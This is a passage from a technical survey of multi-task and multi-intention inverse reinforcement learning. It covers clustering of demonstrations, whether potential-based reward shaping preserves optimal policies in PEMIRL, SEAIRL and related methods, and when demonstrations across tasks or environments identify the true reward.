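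The experiments tested the method on a simulated robot that removes blemished onions from a conveyor belt. The expert uses two techniques seen at a real processing plant: inspecting onions one by one, or rolling several at once, which is faster but less accurate. The method found two clusters in most runs and one in the others. With 12 blemished onions among 24, the expert removed four by inspecting onions one by one, and the learned version of this technique removed three. One earlier method removed two, and another removed three but also threw out a good onion. These differences are too small to rank the methods with much confidence. The learned version also sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly, because a weight in its reward was too low.

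Both methods require known dynamics, and planning for every candidate reward limits them to fairly small problems.

### Clustering behaviour before learning rewards

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) applies this approach to continuous control with adversarial training. Its method, CoMI-IRL, groups the recordings before it learns any rewards. A transformer turns each recording into a vector, and training pulls vectors from parts of the same recording together and pushes vectors from different recordings apart. A graph-based algorithm then finds the clusters and their number, and AIRL or GAIL runs separately on each cluster. When recordings of a new behaviour arrive, CoMI-IRL adjusts the transformer and trains a reward only for the new cluster.

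Mone and colleagues compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, a successor to InfoGAIL that needs K in advance and labels for a small share of the recordings. The scores in the table measure how well the clusters match the true behaviours, where 1 is a perfect match. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm touches a target, and in Pusher, an arm pushes an object.

| Method | Reacher | Pusher | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
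|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMI-IRL | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, correct K | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did much worse when K was too high. CoMI-IRL's policies also came closer to the experts' performance in all five environments. Pusher and Hopper are easy cases, though, because a standard clustering method with the correct K separated the raw recordings perfectly.

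Mone and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones using the EPIC distance, which is unaffected by shaping and scale and runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1. With AIRL, CoMI-IRL's distance was 0.34 on Pusher, 0.44 on half-cheetah, 0.56 on Hopper and 0.61 on Walker. Ess-InfoGAIL's best results were between 0.62 and 0.68. The clusters for Pusher, half-cheetah and Hopper were perfect, so the remaining errors there must come from learning a reward for a single behaviour rather than from mixed intentions. AIRL is trained separately on each cluster, so the clusters share no reward parameters and each needs enough recordings to train AIRL by itself.

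In Reacher, the experts had six behaviours, but CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters because it split each behaviour by whether the arm bent its elbow up or down. This split is useful to someone who wants to control the arm's posture, but the true reward depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target. A reward learned from the "elbow up" recordings penalises reaching the same target with the elbow down. With AIRL, these separate rewards had an average EPIC distance of 0.71. Combining each pair by taking the higher of its two rewards reduced the distance to 0.54.

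## Does reward shaping still leave the best policy unchanged?

AIRL, PEMIRL and SEAIRL all train their policies on a reward that includes a shaping term. Ng and colleagues' shaping invariance result guarantees that this term leaves the best policy unchanged in single-task AIRL, where the potential h depends only on the state. PEMIRL's potential also depends on the task m, and SEAIRL's depends on a sub-task c that can change at any step. The best policy stays the same when h depends on m, but when h depends on c, it does so only if each half of the shaping term uses the right value of c.

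### A task that stays fixed

Suppose an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the same m throughout. After discounting, the shaping terms of the first three steps are

[γh(s₁, m) − h(s₀, m)] + [γ²h(s₂, m) − γh(s₁, m)] + [γ³h(s₃, m) − γ²h(s₂, m)]

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ cancel. After N steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γ^N h(s_N, m) − h(s₀, m)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and h is bounded, then γ^N h(s_N, m) shrinks to zero and the shaping terms add up to −h(s₀, m). The agent chooses neither its starting state nor m, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Likewise, in any later state s, shaping lowers the value of every action by h(s, m), so the best action stays the best. The maximum-entropy policy doesn't change either, because its probabilities depend only on differences between action values.

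Yu and colleagues do not prove that reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in PEMIRL, but this follows from Ng and colleagues' theorem, applied to each value of m separately. It doesn't require the deterministic, decomposable dynamics that AIRL's recovery theorem does. The potentials cancel along every path, so they also cancel on average when the dynamics are random, and the dynamics may differ from task to task.

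The result also holds when the dynamics change after training. In Fu and colleagues' example of the swapped buttons, a shaped reward misled the agent because it was attached to the button instead of the next state. The shaping term there comes from the potentials h(A) = 1, h(B) = −1 and h(S) = 0, with γ = 1. If h(s′) − h(s) is computed from the state the agent actually reaches, it gives +1 for entering A, whichever button leads there. PEMIRL's reward takes the next state as an input, so a new policy can safely train on all of f, including h, in a maze with a moved barrier.

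### What happens at the end of an episode

Most experiments use episodes that end, and then γ^N h(s_N, m) does not vanish. It depends on where the agent finishes, so it can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states:

| Final state | True reward for entering | Potential | Shaped reward for entering, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
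| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The agent chooses between g₁ and g₂ from a state with zero potential. It should go to g₂, but under the shaped reward it goes to g₁. The same happens for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.10.

Grześ's solution is to set the potential of an episode's final state to zero. The last shaping reward is then minus the potential of the second-to-last state, which cancels what the agent has gained from shaping along the way. The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, and a state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in another episode that passes through it. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the sum of shaping rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which, like that of the final state, depends on the agent's choices.

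Neither AIRL's formula nor PEMIRL's sets the final potential to zero. A final potential can change a maximum-entropy agent's policy even if it favours the correct goal. Suppose the left end of the corridor is worth 5 points to an agent that wants it and has a leftover potential of 2, while every other cell has a potential of zero. The best walk stays the same, but the agent behaves as if the goal were worth 7 points and reaches it 99.3% of the time instead of 94.9%.

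The γ in the shaping term must also match the discount factor the agent uses when it learns, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Yu and colleagues write their objective as an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps, which fits their shaping term only if γ = 1. With γ = 0.99 in the shaping term and no discounting in the objective, 1% of each intermediate state's potential would not cancel. A state with a potential of 50 would then lower the agent's total reward by 0.5 per visit. Using the same discount factor in both avoids this.

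### A wrong or uncertain task

At meta-testing, the learner has only an estimate m̂ of the task. The reward is then

r(s, m̂) + γh(s′, m̂) − h(s, m̂)

The cancellation works for any fixed value, correct or not, so this reward has the same optimal policies as r(s, m̂) alone. If a user wants the right end of the corridor and the inference network infers "left", the agent goes left 94.9% of the time with or without shaping, provided the final potential is zero, so the error comes entirely from r. Even a reward for "right" combined with a potential for "left" would give the correct policy, as long as neither value changed during the episode.

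A wrong potential can still slow learning. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that a fixed potential has the same effect as initializing the agent's value estimates with it. A potential for the wrong task therefore acts like bad initial estimates, which the agent corrects through experience. The agent can't correct a reward for the wrong task this way, because all its experience comes with that reward.

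Instead of choosing one value of m, a learner could average over its belief b(m), the probability it gives to each task. The average of the shaping terms is

Σ b(m) × [γh(s′, m) − h(s, m)] = γh̄(s′) − h̄(s), where h̄(s) = Σ b(m) × h(s, m)

The averaged potential h̄ depends only on the state as long as the belief stays fixed, so averaging again gives a valid shaping term. But averaging the task rewards does change behaviour. With a belief of 80% in "left" and 20% in "right", the corridor's averaged reward is 4 points at the left end and 1 point at the right. An agent trained on it reaches the left end 84.9% of the time and the right end 4.2%. These statements about wrong and averaged values of m are all deductions from the telescoping sum.

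### When the sub-task changes

The simplest way to give AIRL a sub-task variable is to take PEMIRL's shaping term and write c in place of m:

γh(s′, c) − h(s, c)

Both potentials use the sub-task that is current during the step. If c changes from c_old to c_new when the agent arrives in state s at time t, the step into s adds γ^t h(s, c_old) and the step out of s subtracts γ^t h(s, c_new). They no longer cancel, and each switch leaves a remainder:

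γ^t × [h(s, c_old) − h(s, c_new)]

A small counterexample shows the damage. Both it and the remainder formula are deductions, and do not come from the papers on these methods. Suppose sub-task A is "go to x" and sub-task B is "go to y", where x and y are neighbouring states. It is natural for each potential to be high at its own goal, so let

h(x, A) = h(y, B) = 2 and h(x, B) = h(y, A) = 0

Let γ = 1, and suppose the sub-task switches whenever the agent reaches the current goal. The agent starts in y under A, goes to x, and returns to y under B:

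| Step | Sub-task during the step | Sub-task on arrival | h(s′, c) − h(s, c) | h(s′, c′) − h(s, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y to x | A | B | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| x to y | B | A | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Whole loop | | | 4 | 0 |

With both potentials evaluated under the current sub-task, the agent earns 4 points per loop and ends up where it began, in y under A, so it can repeat the loop forever. If the true reward is 10 points for leaving through an exit next to y, the best policy is to leave at once. With shaping, the agent earns 12 points from three loops and can always earn more by delaying its exit.

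Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a test for this kind of fault. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle must add up to zero, and those on the loop from y to x and back do not.

Discounting limits the gain but doesn't necessarily remove it. With γ = 0.9, each step of the loop earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, so looping forever is worth 18 points, which is still more than the 10 points for leaving immediately.

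The agent can benefit from the switches without controlling them. Suppose c changes from A to B at step ten, whatever the agent does. The remainder is +2 if the agent is in x at that moment and −2 if it is in y. The shaping term therefore gives the agent 4 more points for being in x than in y, even if the true reward is the same in both states.

### Making the sub-task part of the state

The last column of the table uses a different shaping term:

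γh(s′, c′) − h(s, c)

Here c′ is the sub-task after the agent arrives in s′. Each step now adds the same potential that the next step subtracts, even if the sub-task has just changed. After N steps, the discounted shaping terms sum to γ^N h(s_N, c_N) − h(s₀, c₀), with no extra terms from sub-task switches.

This is Ng and colleagues' theorem again, with the pair (s, c) as the state. Being in x under sub-task A and being in x under sub-task B count as different states, each with its own potential, so a change of sub-task is an ordinary move between states. Chen and colleagues' method, MH-AIRL, already treats (s, c) as its state.

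As in the earlier cases, the final potential must be zero under every sub-task, and the agent must not choose c₀. If it did, −h(s₀, c₀) would depend on the policy. In the example, an agent that starts in x would lose 2 points by choosing A as its first sub-task and nothing by choosing B. Setting c₀ to a fixed placeholder avoids this.

Another solution is to leave the sub-task out of the potential. *oIRL* (2020) combines AIRL with options, which are skills that each have a policy and a rule for when to stop. Every option has its own reward, but they all share one potential:

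f(s, a, s′) = r_c(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the options' values in state s, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each option there. Since V doesn't depend on the current option, the shaping terms still cancel when the agent switches options. But a shared potential can't reflect how promising a state is for a particular sub-task. For example, the middle of the corridor gets the same potential whether the walker is still looking for the key or already carrying it. The transfer tests in *oIRL* ran trained policies directly in changed environments and did not train new ones on the learned rewards, so they provide no evidence about the shaping term.

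### Potentials and beliefs that change over time

So far, h has been a fixed function. During training, however, h is a network that keeps changing, and a learner may also revise its belief about the task in the middle of an episode. Devlin and Kudenko proved that neither the potentials nor the shaping rewards have to settle down. They add the time to the potential:

γh(s′, t′) − h(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. Each state on the path gets one potential, fixed on arrival, which the agent gains on entering the state and loses on leaving it, so the sum still telescopes however much h changes between visits.

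One test of this used a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the agent's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Neither potential converged. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the agents learned the 41-step route on average, although more slowly than agents without shaping.

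This version also gave the goal a random potential between 0 and 50, so it didn't follow Grześ's rule about final states. That didn't change the best policy, because there was only one goal and no discounting, and the goal's potential averaged 25 whichever route the agent took.

The same method works for a belief that changes during an episode. Suppose the agent arrives in x believing that A and B are equally likely. With the potentials from the counterexample, x has an averaged potential of 1. Before the agent leaves, new evidence raises its belief in A to 90%, which raises the averaged potential to 1.8. If the program adds 1 on arrival and subtracts 1.8 on departure, the agent loses 0.8 points just because it learned something. If the program uses the belief from the time of arrival for both calculations, the two amounts cancel. This application to beliefs is a deduction from Devlin and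 Kudenko's formula. It covers only the shaping term. If the task reward also depends on the belief, a change of belief still changes the agent's objective.

An agent's actions can also affect its belief, for example when it explores to find out which task it faces. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) handle this complication in *BAMDP Shaping* by including the agent's whole history in the state. A potential can then depend on anything the agent has seen, such as the number of different states it has visited. They prove that shaping with such a potential preserves the optimal learning procedure in meta-reinforcement learning, where the aim is to collect as much reward as possible while learning about an unknown environment.

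The guarantee needs a stronger condition in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy is judged at the end of training and the history keeps growing from one episode to the next. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds here if the potential is bounded and never decreases. Such a potential eventually levels off, so the agent can't keep collecting rewards from it. A belief-weighted potential such as h̄ rises and falls as the agent moves, so it doesn't meet their condition. But if the belief resets at the start of each episode, one can treat the state and belief together as a single state and apply Ng and colleagues' theorem directly.

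### Does SEAIRL's shaping term cancel?

The shaping term in Yoo and Seo's SEAIRL, γh(s′, c′) − h(s, c), has the correct form for a sub-task c that changes. The network that infers c′ uses no information from before the last step, so the pair (s, c) contains everything needed to predict the next pair and can be treated as a state.

But SEAIRL keeps two copies of the potential network. The term for the current state uses the latest copy, h_new, and the term for the next state uses a delayed copy, h_old:

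γh_old(s′, c′) − h_new(s, c)

The design comes from EAIRL. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) adopted it in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because a target that stays fixed for a while makes training more stable. They updated the delayed copy every five training rounds when learning rewards and every two when learning policies.

The telescoping sum shows what the delay does. The step into a state adds h_old and the step out of it subtracts h_new, so every state between the start and the end leaves a remainder:

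γ^t × [h_old(s_t, c_t) − h_new(s_t, c_t)]

Unlike the remainder in the counterexample, this one appears at every step, whether or not the sub-task changes. It works like an extra reward for visiting states whose potential has recently fallen. If a state's potential has fallen by 0.1 since the delayed copy's last update, an agent that stays there for 100 steps gains about 10 points, ignoring discounting. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires a single potential for each visit and SEAIRL uses two.

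SEAIRL's algorithm updates the latest copy again before the discriminator and the policy use it, so the two copies differ even in the first round after synchronisation. The remainder disappears only when the potential stops changing. Yoo and Seo do not discuss the remainder, and their experiments compare whole methods, so it is unclear how much it matters in practice. Using the same copy for both states would remove it, but might make training less stable.

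SEAIRL also trains its policy on terms that are not shaping terms at all. One rewards behaviour from which the network can infer the sub-task. Another penalises the mismatch between the potential, the policy and the inverse model. Qureshi and colleagues analysed this penalty for EAIRL, using the absolute size of the mismatch and assuming that the inverse model's side is the larger. With a weight of λ on the penalty, the potentials in the policy's reward become

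γh(s′) − (1 − λ)h(s)

With λ = 1, the second potential disappears, and the agent receives a bonus for entering states with high empowerment. In the corridor, empowerment is about 0.41 higher in the inner cells than at the ends, so with γ close to 1 the agent would earn that much more per step by staying away from both goals. Qureshi and colleagues intend the bonus, and they used λ = 1 for learning rewards. For learning policies they used λ = 0.001, which leaves the shaping term almost intact. SEAIRL squares the mismatch, so the potentials do not combine as neatly. Its penalty also isn't a difference of potentials and can change the best policy.

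These extra terms affect only the policy trained alongside the reward. A new agent trained on the finished reward doesn't receive them, and the potential network has stopped changing by then. If the program uses one copy of that network throughout and sets the potential to zero at the end of each episode, SEAIRL's shaping term cancels exactly.

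## Do demonstrations of several tasks recover the true rewards?

When the shaping term cancels, an agent trained on the learned reward behaves as if it had been trained on r alone, but r may still differ from the expert's true reward. In single-task AIRL, r equals the true reward up to a constant if the conditions of the recovery theorem hold. The same proof works for each value of m separately, but the methods built on AIRL depart from the theorem's conditions in several ways.

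### The proof, one task at a time

Suppose training has reached its ideal end point, so that for every task m the policy matches the expert and the discriminator outputs 1/2 at every step. As in single-task AIRL, f then equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the expert's advantage for task m. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward R(s, m) depends only on the state and the task, this means

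r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m) = R(s, m) + γV(s′, m) − V(s, m)

Write k(s, m) for the gap V(s, m) − h(s, m) between the expert's value function and the learned potential. Rearranging gives

r(s, m) − R(s, m) + k(s, m) = γk(s′, m)

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so k must be the same in all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. If the dynamics are decomposable, a chain of such links connects every pair of states, and k is the same everywhere. Call this value k(m). Then

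r(s, m) = R(s, m) − (1 − γ)k(m), and h(s, m) = V(s, m) − k(m)

This is Fu and colleagues' proof with the task variable m included in every step. Yu and colleagues cite the single-task theorem but don't give a version with m.

Each task has its own constant, so k("left") and k("right") can differ. The task never changes during an episode, so no state leads both to "middle cell, task left" and to "middle cell, task right", and the links never cross from one task to another. If a sub-task variable c switches during the episode, however, the switches can link the pairs (s, c) across sub-tasks. If they link all the pairs, a single constant applies to every sub-task.

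### When a constant changes behaviour

Adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount when episodes have a fixed length or never end. When the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the constant can change which policy is optimal.

Suppose a corridor episode ends when the walker reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 5 points, and γ = 0.9. From the middle, the walker can arrive on the second step, so going there is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. Now add 1 point to every step. Going to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 points, but staying away forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, so the best policy is never to arrive. Adding a negative constant can instead make ending the episode quickly worthwhile, even by failing.

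Because the constants differ by task, one trained network can have this fault for "left" but not for "right". Testing a few tasks won't rule it out for the others.

One remedy is to treat the end of the episode as a state that the agent never leaves, and to learn its reward as for any other state. The agent then keeps receiving the constant after the episode ends. In the example, arriving is now worth 6.4 + 0.81 × 10 = 14.5 points, which is 4.5 more than staying away, as it should be. This works only if the end state is linked to the others, which requires some state from which the agent can either finish or carry on.

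The constants also prevent comparisons between tasks. Suppose the learned reward for "left" is 7 at the left end and 2 elsewhere, while the reward for "right" is 5 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Each group gains 5 points by being at its goal instead of somewhere else, so the 7 doesn't mean that left-seekers care more about their goal.

Even these differences are comparable only if the experts give equal weight to keeping their choices random. Cao and colleagues represent this weight with a parameter λ, and the logarithm of the policy is then the advantage divided by λ. AIRL's formula sets λ to 1. A careless walker with a 10-point goal and λ = 2 produces the same walks as a careful one with a 5-point goal and λ = 1, so AIRL learns the same reward for both.

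### The task variable has no fixed meaning

PEMIRL can assign codes to tasks in any way, as long as all its networks use the same assignment. If the code m is continuous, applying any reversible transformation to it in every network leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. A code from one training run therefore can't be reused in another, and a code halfway between those of two tasks may not represent a task halfway between them.

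This matters for values of m that never occurred in training, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose training covers only goals at the two ends of the corridor, and the learner receives a code halfway between them. Two reward networks that agree perfectly on the training tasks might respond differently, one with a peak in the middle cell and the other with two half-sized peaks at the ends. Which one training produces depends on the network and on how densely the training tasks cover the range.

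### Random dynamics and rewards for actions

With deterministic dynamics and state-only rewards, Cao and colleagues show that the linking condition is necessary as well as sufficient. In the chessboard grid, every move changes the colour of the agent's cell. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting 1 from every white cell doesn't change the agent's choices, because the discounted loss of 0.9 × 1 on the next white cell cancels the 0.9 gained on black. But if a later environment lets the agent stay put, it can collect an extra 0.9 per step by waiting on black. With a task variable, each task can have a different error of this kind.

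Random dynamics cause a different problem. The expert's probability of choosing an action can't depend on where the action leads, but AIRL's f includes the potential of the state the agent reaches. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with value 0 or a state with value 2. If h equals the value function and γ = 0.9, f differs by 1.8 between the two outcomes, while the logarithm of the expert's policy is the same for both. Unless h is equal in the two states, the discriminator can't output 1/2 for both outcomes, so the proof's starting assumption fails. Fu and colleagues suggest reading f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

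The problem is AIRL's formula, not the data. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for recovering a state-only reward from a perfectly known policy, even when the dynamics are random. Roughly, the expert's choice of action must be able to affect the expected value of every non-constant potential. They point out that Fu and colleagues' linking condition isn't clear enough about the role of actions. If the agent has only one action and it can lead to any state, all the states are linked, but observing the agent gives no information about its reward. The linking condition is enough if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

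A gap in the proof needn't ruin a method in practice, and PEMIRL still did fairly well in a maze with slightly noisy movement.

The theorem also excludes true rewards that depend on the action, such as a penalty for effort. A state-only r can't represent such a penalty. An r that also depends on the action can represent it, but can also include shaping terms. The true reward in PEMIRL's maze includes a penalty for moving too fast, which fits the theorem only if speed is part of the state.

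### Demonstrations under the wrong label

The proof assumes that all demonstrations with a given m come from experts with the same reward. Suppose 10% of the corridor walks labelled "left" come from experts who seek the right end. The reward that fits this mixture is 4.90 points at the left end and 2.76 at the right, instead of 5 and 0. An agent next to the right end with one step remaining would enter that end 89% of the time, compared with 33% under the true reward.

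Without labels, even an unlimited number of demonstrations may not determine the rewards. In the corridor, 94.9% of left-seekers reach the left end and 0.6% reach the right. A different population could have left-seekers who reach the left end 95.5% of the time and never reach the right, and right-seekers who do the reverse. If each population has equal numbers of left-seekers and right-seekers, 47.8% of its pooled walks reach each end and 4.5% reach neither. No method can tell from the pooled walks whether left-seekers are indifferent to the right end or always avoid it. Longer demonstrations narrow the range of possible rewards, because each contains several choices made for the same task.

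### The pull of the information term

PEMIRL adds another source of error, because its reward trains on more than the fit to the experts. The objective for the reward is

maximise −KL₁ + w × L_info

KL₁ is again the mismatch with the experts, and w is the weight of the information term. At the AIRL solution, KL₁ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so PEMIRL stays there only if the gradient of L_info is also zero. By Yu and colleagues' Lemma 2, this gradient is, for each m, the covariance between log q(m|τ) and G(τ), the sum of the reward's gradients along the trajectory. The covariance would be zero if either quantity were constant, but usually neither is, and trajectories that collect more of the reward for task m tend to make m easier to infer. The gradient therefore points away from the AIRL solution, and the combined objective has its optimum somewhere else. This conclusion, like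 the corridor figures below, is deduced from Lemma 2 and doesn't appear in their paper.

Take the true rewards in the corridor and an inference network that gives the exact probability of each task. For m = "left", the gradient of L_info is about +0.06 for the reward at the left end and −0.03 for the reward at the right end. Solving for the point where the two parts of the objective balance, with correctly labelled walks, gives these rewards for "left":

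| Weight of the information term | Reward at the left end | Reward at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AIRL with a task variable) | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 (as in PEMIRL's experiments) | 5.07 | −0.37 |
| 1 (as in PEMIRL's derivation) | 5.54 | −1.58 |

Left-seekers are indifferent to the right end under the true reward, but the learned reward penalises it because going there makes the task harder to infer. With a weight of 0.1, the error is small.

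It can grow when q supplies the labels. As the reward for the wrong end falls, q's labels for walks that reach an end become more certain, and q assigns fewer right-ending walks to "left". The data used to fit the reward then shift in the same direction. The pooled walks can't rule out left-seekers who avoid the right end completely, so the data don't stop this drift, although limiting training might.

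The gradient vanishes if every trajectory identifies its task with certainty, because log q is then always zero. Long demonstrations of clearly different tasks, such as running forwards and running backwards, nearly meet this condition, so the bias should be small for them. It should be larger for short demonstrations or for tasks that lead to similar behaviour.

### Which methods meet the conditions

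| Method | Learned reward | Does the recovery theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL | r(s, m) | The form is right, but the information term and inferred labels can move the solution |
| SMILe | None | No, because its discriminator is flat once the policy matches the experts |
| SEAIRL | r(s, a, c) | No, because r depends on the action and the discriminator doesn't train h |
| MH-AIRL | r(s, c, m) | The form is right if (s, c) counts as the state, but the policy also trains on two information terms |

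PEMIRL comes closest to recovering the true rewards. MH-AIRL has an additional difficulty because its theorem requires a true reward that depends on the skill c. The demonstrations don't record skills, so the learner has to guess them, and such a reward may not exist.

### Do more tasks reduce the ambiguity?

A count of the unknowns suggests that demonstrations of a hundred tasks wouldn't let a learner work out what it couldn't learn from one. With n states and k actions, a reward r(s, a) consists of nk numbers. The expert's action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state, which Cao and colleagues identify with the expert's value function. A second task in the same environment adds nk unknowns and n(k − 1) observations, which leaves 2n numbers undetermined in total.

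Related tasks can reduce the number of demonstrations the learner needs, as they did in Gleave and Habryka's gridworld. But this depends on an assumption about how the rewards are related. Gleave and Habryka note that if the rewards are unrelated, one can't do better than running single-task IRL on each task.

Demonstrations of one reward in several environments are far more informative. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and two buttons. In the first environment, the "stay" button keeps the agent where it is and the "switch" button moves it to the other state. The expert gets 1 point per step for being in Y, and γ = 0.9. In either state, a maximum-entropy expert presses the button that leads to Y 71% of the time. Two rewards explain this behaviour equally well:

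| State and button | Reward for being in Y | Reward for pressing the button that leads to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 0 | 0 |
| X, switch | 0 | 0.9 |
| Y, stay | 1 | 0.9 |
| Y, switch | 1 | 0 |

The two possible rewards, one for states and one for buttons, differ by a shaping term with a potential of 1 in Y and 0 in X. A second expert who wants to be in X doesn't help to choose between them, because either kind of reward can explain that expert's behaviour too.

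Suppose the first expert now acts in an environment where the buttons have swapped functions. An expert who wants to be in Y still heads there 71% of the time, while one who cares about the buttons presses the same ones as before and so heads for Y only 29% of the time. The new behaviour therefore shows which of these the expert cares about, and in this example it determines all four numbers up to a common constant.

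AIRL achieves the same result with one environment by restricting rewards to functions of the state, since only the first column of the table depends on the state alone. PEMIRL relies entirely on that restriction because its tasks all share the same dynamics.

SMILe's walker experiment had the more informative kind of data, but SMILe learns no reward that could benefit from it.

### How different the environments must be

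Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine a reward up to a constant if their dynamics or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. If shaping a reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same shaped reward, demonstrations from the two environments can't distinguish the original reward from the shaped one.

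This condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) reduced it to a matrix rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they subtract γ times the transition matrix from the identity matrix and place the results for the two environments side by side. They then stack these blocks for all the actions. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The two-button example has two states and its matrix has rank 3, as required. The condition also held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments they tried, each with 18 states and five actions.

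In some environments, the true reward cannot be recovered however many experts one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. An expert who enjoys sunny days behaves no differently from one who doesn't, because neither can change the weather. For the same reason, the missing information is often unimportant. In a windy gridworld, the reward remained ambiguous, but experts in four wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern.

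Their other example is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when productivity was much more volatile. When the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered the weights exactly.

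These results assume perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, an environment can pass the rank test even though its demonstrations reveal almost nothing about the rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions in which the expert is rewarded for being in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

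The rank test succeeds for any β above zero, but the expert has so little influence on the next state that its behaviour barely depends on the reward. Even the opposite of the true reward, a penalty for being in state 1, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. An agent trained on this opposite reward does very badly in a third environment, where actions control the next state.

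Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping terms that are possible in an environment form a flat space, like a plane through the origin, and the angle θ between two such spaces measures how different the environments are. (It is the second of the so-called principal angles, because the first is always zero.) If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, an agent trained on that reward in any environment falls short of the optimum by at most

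ε̂ / (C × sin²(θ/2))

C is a constant that depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. The bound is often loose because, with the usual entropy bonus, it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). The paper's gridworld experiments agree with the direction of the bound. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learned reward transferred better to new conditions when the wind was stronger.

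Villin and colleagues' method chooses the next environment by how much it would add to what the learner has already learned. They tested it on 100 random mazes, all with the same reward. When the method chose the mazes from the start, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it went through the mazes in turn. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which indicates that the other cells are all worth the same.

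In another test, Villin and colleagues trained on ten very different environments and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones. The loss was 0.126 with chosen environments, 0.196 when the learner took them in turn and 0.244 with a single environment. More demonstrations can't remove all of this error, because an aspect of the reward stays unknown if no training environment provides information about it. The method also requires a small number of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, so nobody has yet shown that it works with neural-network rewards like AIRL's.

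### Changing a known part of the reward

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) instead model each task's reward as the sum of an unknown part shared by all tasks and a part the learner knows. Gleave and Habryka note that this can resolve ambiguity that IRL on a single task can't.

A corridor walker who makes no mistakes always goes to the better end, so walks to the left show only that the left end is worth more. Adding a known bonus to the right end can show how much more. If the walker still goes left when the bonus is 4 points but goes right when it is 6, the left end must be worth between 4 and 6 points more than the right. The bonus is less necessary with a maximum-entropy walker, because the share of walks to each end already indicates how much more one is worth.

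According to Villin and colleagues' summary, a learner that chooses the tasks can identify the reward if it sees the expert's full policy in each one. If an adversary chooses the tasks, the learner still makes only a limited number of mistakes. Cao and colleagues add that the identification result applies to state-only rewards and determines them up to a shift and a scale.

Known bonuses alone can't rule out shaping, though. Adding the same shaping term to the unknown part of the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in every task with the same dynamics, whatever the bonuses are. Ruling out shaping still requires tasks with different dynamics or a restriction such as state-only rewards.

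### Learning a shared reward and a specific one

Often the learner knows neither part. Experts may agree about what the task is but differ in style, or have different goals but agree on what to avoid. It is then natural to write

R(s, m) = R₀(s) + g(s, m)

where R₀ is the shared reward and g is specific to the task or person. This split is ambiguous even if R(s, m) is known perfectly. Any function u(s) can move from one part to the other, because R₀ + u and g − u have the same sum.

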